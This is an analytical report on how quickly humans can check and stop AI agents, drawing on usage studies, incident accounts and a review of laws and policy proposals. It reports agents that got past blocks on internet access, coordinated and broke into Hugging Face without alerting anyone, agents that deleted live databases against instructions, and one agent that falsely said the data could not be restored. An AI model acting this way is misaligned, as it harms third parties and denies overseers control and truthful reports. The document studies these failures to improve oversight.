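In interviews that accompany the survey, developers said they deliberately kept runs short by limiting the number of steps, partly because agents' plans were unpredictable. In 16 of 20 cases, they had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

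These findings are compatible with Anthropic's long turns. Pan and colleagues count each system once, however much people use it, so a few heavily used agents with long runs could account for a large share of agent activity even if most systems stop after ten steps.

A limit on steps per task does not limit how many tasks an agent completes between human checks. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work while nobody waited for an answer, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. If an agent takes eight steps on each of 500 requests overnight, it will have taken 4,000 steps by the time staff review the results in the morning.

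### Agents that wait for people

The newest figures, for Anthropic's staff, are in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio in the research organisation was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper. An employee who only supervised could therefore give each hour of agent work an average of ten minutes' attention, or about three minutes in research.

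Claude agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026). At that rate, a five-hour session contains one hour of work, so session length greatly overstates how long an agent runs unsupervised.

These agents do stop and wait for people, but the waiting gives people a reason to answer quickly or let the agents stop less often. Employees also use agents to manage other agents, for example by having one review another's output. The share of interactive sessions devoted to such work rose from 10% to 22%.

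Many employees can no longer read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights an estimate that reading the output of one person's agents for a week would take from 12 hours in marketing and communications to 424 hours in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours a week would get through less than a tenth of it. Engineers can test code without reading every line, but someone reviewing legal advice has no equally quick test.

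### Watching more closely or checking less?

Claude Code users can let the agent act without approving each action. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work but watch it and step in when necessary. If experienced users had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less often.

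The same figures could mean that experienced users check less. Users who no longer approve actions can't refuse them, so they object mainly by interrupting. They could interrupt more often than before and still miss more problems.

The number of interruptions per turn may also mislead because experienced users probably give the agent more to do in each turn. Anthropic's later study found that a prompt led to about five actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. It rated people's expertise in the task rather than how long they had used Claude Code. But if turns grew by the same proportion as people gained experience with Claude Code, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though they rose from 5 to 9 per 100 turns.

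Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching mistakes. They interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

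Among Anthropic's own employees, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, which would make the drop harmless. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and it could miss the same faults that an inattentive user would.

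Evidence about the finished code is somewhat reassuring. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that engineers deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. This rate would probably have risen eventually if people had stopped checking and the code had become much worse, but it does not reflect faults that no one has found.

Experienced users very likely check a smaller share of the agent's actions one by one. This may weaken oversight only slightly, since many of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command when asked. But that does not mean watching the agent works better than checking each action, and none of these figures measure the share of serious faults that experienced users catch.

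### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test would be to plant harmless faults in ordinary sessions and compare how many the same people catch as they gain experience. After they stop approving each action, they should catch at least as many if they have moved to active monitoring, but catch fewer or catch them later if they are checking less. Users would have to agree to the test in advance without knowing when to expect a fault.

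Anthropic could use logs, without planting errors, to measure the time from an agent's first wrong action to the user's interruption. A user who is watching should often interrupt within a few actions, while one who returns at the end will find the mistake only after the agent has built on it. Counting interruptions per consequential action would also correct for longer turns.

Another useful measure is the time between the end of a turn and the next prompt. Claude Code writes an average of 2,400 words per turn, which takes almost ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A user who replies after 20 seconds has not read all of an average turn. They may have run a test instead, so the analysis would also need to record whether users opened the changed files or ran the code.

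On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which software checks actions instead of the user, the default for new sessions on three of its subscription plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it. This created a natural experiment in which researchers could compare how interruptions and later repairs changed in each group. They would have to allow for the automated checker, which blocks some dangerous commands before a user could catch them. The February figures on auto-approval come from a time when users had to approve each action by default, so they are no longer a good guide to current practice.

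Outsiders cannot make most of these comparisons, because AI companies hold the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) admits that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies of its usage data, but collected the data itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how well people oversee agents, and plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor them. Catch rates and delays would be more useful measures than the number of interruptions.

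### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also create a checkpoint by stopping to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

| Reason Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
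| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

An agent that stops to ask the user a question can do so just before a difficult choice, which is an advantage over scheduled checks. The user also starts with a specific question and does not have to search a long log for signs of trouble. But not every stop is a useful check, since a request for a missing password gives the user little reason to review the work. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

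The main weakness is that an agent has to recognise that something might be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs and found that 72% contained evidence against the agent's error before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. The errors typically began less than a fifth of the way through. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch their errors in time, but it does show that an agent can have the necessary information and still not ask for help.

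A person who supervises many agents also has to decide which questions to answer first. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares the agents to children asking for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. If agents cannot rank their questions by urgency, the person has to open each one to check. Frequent trivial questions can then cause the same approval fatigue as permission prompts.

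A rating of oversight should not treat an agent's questions as guaranteed checks. For example, an agent that asks something every ten minutes on average may ask nothing for three hours if it becomes confident in a wrong plan, so its worst-case unsupervised duration is at least three hours. If separate software pauses the agent after 30 minutes without a human review, the worst case is 30 minutes, and the agent's questions can still bring the person in sooner.

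## What happened when AI agents went unchecked for too long?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ended on 13 July. OpenAI realised a week later that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a test of how well AI models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

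### From the breach to the stop

The times below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives them confidential data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | They first run a command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut off access |
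| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the link to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI made the link almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

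Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own and ended it within about 58 hours of the first leak. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted software with connecting the warning signs. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security tools had picked up signs during the attack, and nobody raised the priority of those signs. The breach began early on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

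Even a response that Saturday night might have come too late to prevent some of the damage. The agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers.

OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs six days after the attack was over. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its version of the joint report with METR, describes how the attack had already weakened on 12 July, partly because many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended at once. A fixed limit on run length would have a similar effect by design.

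No agent raised the alarm, and only a handful of the 1,200 considered telling OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Oversight that relied on agents to ask for help would therefore have produced no checks.

### 105 hours and 17,600 actions

According to the technology company TinyFish, after the agents first ran a command with full system privileges outside the test environment, roughly 105 hours passed and they took roughly 17,600 actions before Hugging Face cut them off.

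The number of actions matches Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the daily totals add up to 17,613. These totals include only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true number may be higher.

The figure of 105 hours is plausible but approximate. The first such command ran at 04:01 on 9 July, so 105 hours would fit if Hugging Face cut off access at about 13:00 on 13 July. The last recorded action came after the cutoff, 106 hours and 13 minutes after that first command. The 17,600 actions cover a slightly longer period of 107 hours and 46 minutes, starting at 02:28 on 9 July.

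Over that period, the agents took an average of 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. On 11 July, the busiest day, they took one every 11 seconds. The agents took about 4,900 actions on 9 and 10 July, before they had taken any confidential data from Hugging Face, so there was plenty of activity to notice while someone could still have prevented the breach.

Most of these actions were probably not consequential decisions. Hugging Face describes a successful path hidden among thousands of failed attempts, in a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. The company also says that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical, so it used AI instead. A person spending 30 seconds on each action would have needed 147 hours, longer than the whole campaign lasted.

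### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before the attack, according to its technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and saw agents using the internet without permission.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts this among the warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

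The third chance came on 5 July, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage. Staff found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took the service offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by just after midnight agents were on the internet again.

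How late OpenAI was therefore depends on when the clock starts.

| Start of the clock | Time until staff began stopping the test runs on 19 July |
|---|---|
| 26 May: agents in earlier training first reach the internet through an internal service | 54 days |
| 27 June: staff decide not to stop the test | 22 days |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet again | 11.7 days |
| 11 July: Hugging Face first leaks data | 8.5 days |
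| 19 July: the alert that led to the stop | 5.6 hours |

On 27 June, the alert worked and staff found out which test had caused it, but they failed when they decided to let the test continue. Their reason may have been understandable, since agents practising hacking will often set off security alarms. But that also made the usual alarms a poor way to tell when this test had gone wrong. Like Knight Capital's technology staff, they needed a rule, agreed beforehand, on when to stop.

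Even the shortest delay in the table was too long. At 14:43 on 19 July, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, OpenAI recorded that agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Staff began stopping the runs nearly three hours later.

### Would a day's warning have been enough?

OpenAI now uses software to monitor its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running at the time.

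OpenAI's claim fits the timeline, because the agents had been on the internet for almost 77 hours before the first leak. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its methods for detecting this kind of behaviour, and a known kind of failure is easier to catch than a new one. METR and Redwood Research did not assess the claim, because their investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident.

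A day's warning would also have been useless if staff had responded as they did on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI has therefore changed how it handles alerts. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under this rule, staff would have had to pause the runs by about one o'clock on 19 July, well before the agents read the secrets. In the Hugging Face attack, a warning a day ahead would have left at least 23 hours to spare. The rule also changes the default to pausing when there is uncertainty. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answered the alert.

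The burden on staff depends on how often the monitor is wrong. Suppose it raises 50 false alarms a week and staff take 20 minutes to investigate each one. They would spend almost 17 hours a week on this, and would probably start dismissing alarms faster. Planted alerts would show whether they were doing so.

### Months in Australia, and a catch in Britain

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

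At least 63 days, and possibly as many as 121, passed between the breach in June and OpenAI telling the government in September. That covers any time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it took to report it. Better monitoring shortens only the first delay. A duty to notify victims within a set time would shorten the second, which matters because a victim that doesn't know about a breach can't change its passwords or check for other intruders. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed the company on the day it made the link.

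A human check worked better in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In July 2026, a human reviewer caught the most serious attempt by an agent to go beyond what the test allowed. This is good evidence that a person can spot serious misconduct, but one case isn't enough to tell how reliably reviewers do so. The institute could estimate their reliability by rechecking a random sample of the runs they passed.

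### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent deleted both the database and the backups stored with it in a single request that took nine seconds. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS could not undo the deletion, but its hosting company later recovered the data.

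Almost no supervisor could notice the request, understand that it concerns the live database, and stop it within nine seconds, even while watching the screen constantly.

Instructions to the agent are not a reliable safeguard either. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use during development from live ones. This protection is much stronger because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

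### Earlier detection or a block beforehand

The remedy that would have helped in one case would have done little in the other.

| Remedy | Hugging Face attack | PocketOS deletion |
|---|---|---|
| An alert when the trouble starts, and a pause within an hour | Stops the agents about 75 hours before the first leak | Comes almost an hour too late |
| A hard block on the harmful action | OpenAI had blocked internet access, but the agents got around the block | Prevents the deletion if the agent has no other way to delete the data |
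| A 48-hour hold on deletions | Doesn't help, because the harm came from access and copying | Gives the company two days to cancel |

A block would have suited the PocketOS deletion because the company could have identified the dangerous action in advance. Agents rarely need to delete a live database in routine work, so requiring a person's approval would cause little delay. Requiring approval for every deleted file would soon lead to approval fatigue. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, less than 1% appeared irreversible, so a company may be able to block or hold those few and leave the rest alone.

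OpenAI's agents had days to look for a way past the barriers, and they shared what they found. Stronger barriers would still have helped, and OpenAI is adding them. But a company that relies only on barriers has to foresee every gap. Monitoring gives it a chance to respond when it has missed one.

Many incidents will need both early detection and blocks because a slow failure can contain fast actions. The Hugging Face attack lasted days, but copying a password takes seconds and can't be undone. Early detection can stop the agents before they reach the password or limit what they do with it afterwards. If even one copied file would be unacceptable, as with some medical records, only a block is quick enough.

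### Failures that nobody noticed

People can report only the failures they notice, so these cases are not a random sample. A company soon notices if an agent deletes its database, because its software stops working. If the agent copies the database instead, the software keeps working and the company may never find out. The public record therefore probably includes too many fast deletions relative to slow, quiet breaches.

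Suppose agents cause 100 quiet breaches. Companies discover 40 of them after an average of 20 days, and never discover the other 60. The recorded average would be 20 days because it leaves out the undiscovered breaches. A regulator that used it to decide how often companies should check their agents would greatly underestimate how long breaches go undetected.

As with soft warnings that traders heed, the record also leaves out successes, so published cases can't show how often human oversight works.

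Some failures are discovered only because another failure prompts people to look. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Sabin. OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs and found that related forms of misconduct had become more common during training. Companies could routinely search old logs this way instead of waiting for a victim to report an attack.

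## What do current rules and proposals say about the timing of human checks?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its staff an hour in total to clear a worrying alert or pause the activity. Laws and government guidance on AI rarely set such a time limit. They usually require that a person be able to step in, without specifying how quickly or how often. Even the EU, which gives trading firms five seconds to raise an alert, has no equivalent limit for AI systems in general.

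### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. According to the text on the legal website activemind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system with a button, or something similar, that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

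*Article 14* sets no times for these abilities, so a stop button might take two seconds or twenty minutes to work. The current wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use, so a regulator could argue that a button that works too late doesn't meet this requirement. Without a figure, the regulator would have to make that argument separately for each system. The only mention of timing in an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that overseers should be able to decide "if, when and how to intervene".

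The Act does require a set number of human checks for software that identifies people from their face or another physical trait. *Article 14* bars the organisation using it from acting on a match until at least two trained people have separately confirmed it, so each check covers one decision. Lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the cases where a mistake does most harm. The Act also sets no minimum review time, so both people could approve a match as quickly as Cigna's doctors denied claims.

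None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act in mid-2026, and according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, so adding response times would probably not resolve the objection.

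The delay could still be useful if Europe's standards bodies use it to set the missing numbers. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, already ties the time between tests to the time before an accident. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one AI standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

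### Deadlines that start after the harm

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. Of these, only the EU AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law cover systems that are already running. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Under the EU Act, a company must suspend its high-risk system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, but no public authority can shut the system down directly. Neither law sets a deadline for the system to stop.

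AI laws do contain deadlines, mostly for what companies must do once a problem has come to light.

| Law | What has to happen | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider reports a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 if someone died, or 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents |
| EU AI Act | A company fixes, withdraws or recalls a system that an authority has found risky | At most 15 working days |
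| California's SB 53 | A developer of the most advanced models reports a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider revokes the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI content | 96 hours |

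A reporting deadline helps other people protect themselves, as it would have after the Medicare breach. It doesn't prevent the first harm, which took nine seconds at PocketOS. Perez also points out that the Californian and New York laws don't specify what officials should do with the reports they receive.

Under a California bill that did not become law, a companion chatbot would have had to stop replying to a user who showed credible signs of a crisis twice within 72 hours. It could have resumed only after a human moderator had reviewed the exchange.

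Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closer to measuring how long an intervention takes. It requires developers to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off a feature, and how long each change would take to reach every place where the system runs. This requirement covers only the last stage of an intervention and sets no maximum time.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

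To find out whether stopping a system is a problem in practice, Perez analysed the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each independently coded 1,400 incidents. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether someone could have stopped it. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these (80%), nothing stopped the system.

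| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that do not act as agents | 883 | 18% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 23% |
| Systems that act over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% |

Autonomous systems are not necessarily easier to stop. Companies and regulators may watch them more closely, or act sooner because they fear worse harm, and Perez says the evidence cannot settle the question. Of the 120 incidents in the last group, 81 involved physical harm, so the 32% figure has limited relevance to software agents. The data also end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

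The results don't separate quick stops from slow ones either. Perez counted it as a stop when US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, and when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. But when a shopping centre withdrew a security robot days after it had hit a small child, Perez coded the incident as having no stop, because the harm was already complete. The difference between these cases is hard to see, and another coder might have classified some of them differently.

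The two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents. Perez settled the rest personally or by rules fixed in advance, which counted the system as stopped if the case stayed unclear. Counting those unclear cases as not stopped would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the labels matched, and changed five. The models' labels for how autonomous a system was matched less often, so the gap between 18% and 32% is less certain than the overall figure.

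Perez also asked what was missing when nobody stopped a system. In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone had the means to stop it but did not use them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had arranged for one. Legal authority was usually what was missing, although this partly reflects a coding rule that treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Among the most autonomous systems, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A law that gives officials the power to stop an agent may therefore achieve little unless it also requires companies to build a way to stop it.

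### Perez's proposals

Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. Cutting off the model doesn't cancel instructions it has already sent, and someone could restart the agent elsewhere after its server is shut down. A company that measures how long a stop takes at only one of these places could therefore record a few seconds even though the agent's work continued for much longer.

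Perez would require whoever controls each place to maintain a way of stopping the agent there. In an emergency, a public agency could order companies that host models or supply computing power to use it. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power over AI developers, but only after an incident. The US government had no such law in June 2026, when it wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so it issued an export order barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore them fully until 1 July.

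Perez also proposes addressing the harm deadline directly, with a law that requires a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect for certain actions. For example, a payment would wait before settling, or a deleted file would stay recoverable. Perez would limit the delay to actions dangerous enough to justify it, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous, but does not say how long it should be.

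The length of the recovery period matters. Suppose a company reviews deletions at nine every weekday morning and needs an hour to reverse one. A file that an agent deletes just after Friday's review has to stay recoverable for 73 hours, until ten on Monday. Under a 48-hour rule, the file could be permanently lost on Sunday, before anyone reviewed the deletion.

Perez also discusses other researchers' proposals for chips that keep working only if a regulator or the manufacturer regularly renews their authorization. Such chips would limit how long a system can run without a new decision to let it continue. But if regulators renewed authorizations automatically, systems could keep running without anyone making that decision.

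### Which actions need a person

Guidance for AI agents focuses on when a person must approve an action. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI calls for organisations to set checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and anything the user has marked as needing approval.

The framework calls for a human check when one of four conditions is met, not after a set time or number of decisions. This suits irreversible actions, but an agent that triggers none of the conditions can run indefinitely, even if it has misread its task.

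Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that every use of a tool needs its own authorization, not just a broad permission at the start. Each time an agent tries to read a file or send a message, software would check whose authority the agent is using, for what task and within what limits. It would check low-risk and high-risk actions alike, and could handle thousands an hour without tiring anyone. People would set the limits beforehand, and could intervene while the agent works and contest the result afterwards.

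Under this arrangement, every action would be checked, though usually not by a human. Surapani and colleagues consider it unresolved how to limit the combined effect of many separately permitted actions. For example, an agent permitted to make payments of up to €500 could make 200 payments of €500 in a morning. Each would pass its own check, but together they would move €100,000.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead classifies the whole agent into one of five levels by whether its user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. At the first level, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. At the second, the user and agent share the work, and the user can take over at any time. At the third, the agent plans and acts over long periods but consults the user for advice and preferences. The user does less at the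 fourth level and only observes at the fifth.

Developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and a very capable agent can still have a low level if it has to consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues also separate an agent's autonomy from what its tools let it do. An agent that performs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy, but it can't do much damage if its only tool is a calculator.

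"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, so that other developers know what to expect before they connect it to their own systems. Certificates would be easier to compare than companies' own descriptions. But the paper's autonomy levels don't specify times or counts, so a level-three agent might consult its user every five minutes or every five hours. The user can also be another AI agent, so a certificate that describes the user as an approver doesn't guarantee that a person approves anything.

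*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who has the authority to stop AI systems, proposes that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. After that date, the agent stops unless someone renews it, much as the US directive on autonomous weapons requires engagements to end within a set time and area. The paper cites a vendor's survey, which it describes as rough, in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. An expiry date would eventually stop such agents even if everyone had forgotten about them, provided the organisation's software blocked any agent without one.

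### Relaxing the checks as an agent proves reliable

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting of AI developers, government institutes and researchers that led to ten principles for managing agents. The tenth bases human checks on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. It covers approval in advance, live monitoring, review in batches and oversight assisted by other AI systems. It also lets organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

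This is sensible because it saves reviewers' attention for agents that need it, but it is hard to decide what counts as proof. Correctly filing 1,000 expense claims shows that an agent can do that task, but not how it would respond to a malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's email. The principle does not set a required number of successes or period of good behaviour.

A pilot in Utah changes the timing of physician checks as the number of patients grows. On 5 October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions to patients who had not visited a doctor. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

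The physician starts in the loop, with one patient per check, and then moves to later review. The numbers are statistically reasonable. If physicians find no mistakes among the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3%, or below about 0.6% if they find none among the first 500. Both figures hold only if the physicians catch every mistake and later patients resemble the earlier ones.

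In the last stage, the rule schedules checks by time instead of by number of prescriptions. With one check a week, the number of prescriptions between checks depends entirely on how many patients use the service. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, the physician reads 30 of them, and a software update makes one in 50 wrong. The physician would have a 45% chance each week of seeing at least one mistake. If the fault began just after a check, about 44 patients on average would receive a wrong prescription before a physician saw a mistake.

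That schedule may be acceptable for acne treatment. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should do little harm. The schedule would be much harder to defend for heart medication. Results from the first 500 cases may also no longer apply after a major change to the software, so the count ought to restart after each one.

### A wait between AI models

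AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, so a hidden flaw in one model could affect its successor's training before anyone finds it. This is the slowest version of the problem, because the relevant check comes between two generations of models and may take months.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a minimum time for human checks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei wants the law to require this wait, along with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

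Existing US policy favours a maximum period rather than a minimum. According to Perez, an executive order of June 2026 requires officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

After OpenAI staff first saw agents using the internet without permission, 54 days passed before they began stopping the test runs. A 60-day wait starting from that first sign would have ended six days after staff began stopping the runs, and a 90-day wait 36 days after. This is only one case, and a wait gives people time to find a problem but doesn't require them to look for one.

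David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that end up serving the companies they regulate. Critics who use it usually argue that large companies can afford testing and paperwork that would put a smaller rival out of business. That is a fair concern about the mandatory assessments, but it applies less to the wait, which would mainly affect whichever companies have the strongest models.

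Rosenbacke and colleagues criticise Amodei's September proposal for evaluators inside AI companies because the evaluators could look at everything and publish what they found, but could not stop anything. They want supervisors who have the authority to halt certain steps, such as a very large training run, and who are paid from a shared fund so that no company can cut off its own critic's pay. Amodei's November plan, which came after they wrote, would partly address this by giving the government the power to block training.

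They also propose that every AI company publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and to check. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review it defined beforehand. A company could start publishing both on its own, without slowing down or revealing what its models can do.

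Rosenbacke and colleagues see no reason why a proper review must be quicker than training, so a long review does not by itself show that anything is wrong. They add that a quick review may be excellent or careless. They treat the gap between review time and training time as a warning, and ask whether a company is accumulating "review debt" by starting on the next model before it has dealt with important findings about the last one. Under their proposal, each company would publish in advance what it has to finish before taking the next step.

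A fixed wait is like a 15-minute trading halt, while a rule that requires a finished review is like a halt that lasts until a person restarts the system. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days, and its one review team needs 120 days for each. With a 90-day wait, the company could use every model on schedule, but the team would fall 30 days further behind with each one. After four models, it would be a whole review behind. A rule that required a finished review would delay every model, starting with the first, unless the company hired more reviewers.

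A completion rule is also easier to manipulate than a date. A company could define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time, or start timing the build late. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the outside supervisor time both the review and the build, and audit the records. A fixed wait needs less judgement, because anyone can count 90 days once they know when the model was ready. People would still have to agree on what makes one model "much stronger" than another.

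## What would oversight tiers based on time look like, and would they work?

None of these laws and proposals sorts AI agents by whether a person could step in before harm becomes permanent. A scheme that did might have the four tiers below, which are an illustration rather than an existing standard. It would rate each type of action separately, because some of an agent's actions may be easier to reverse than others.

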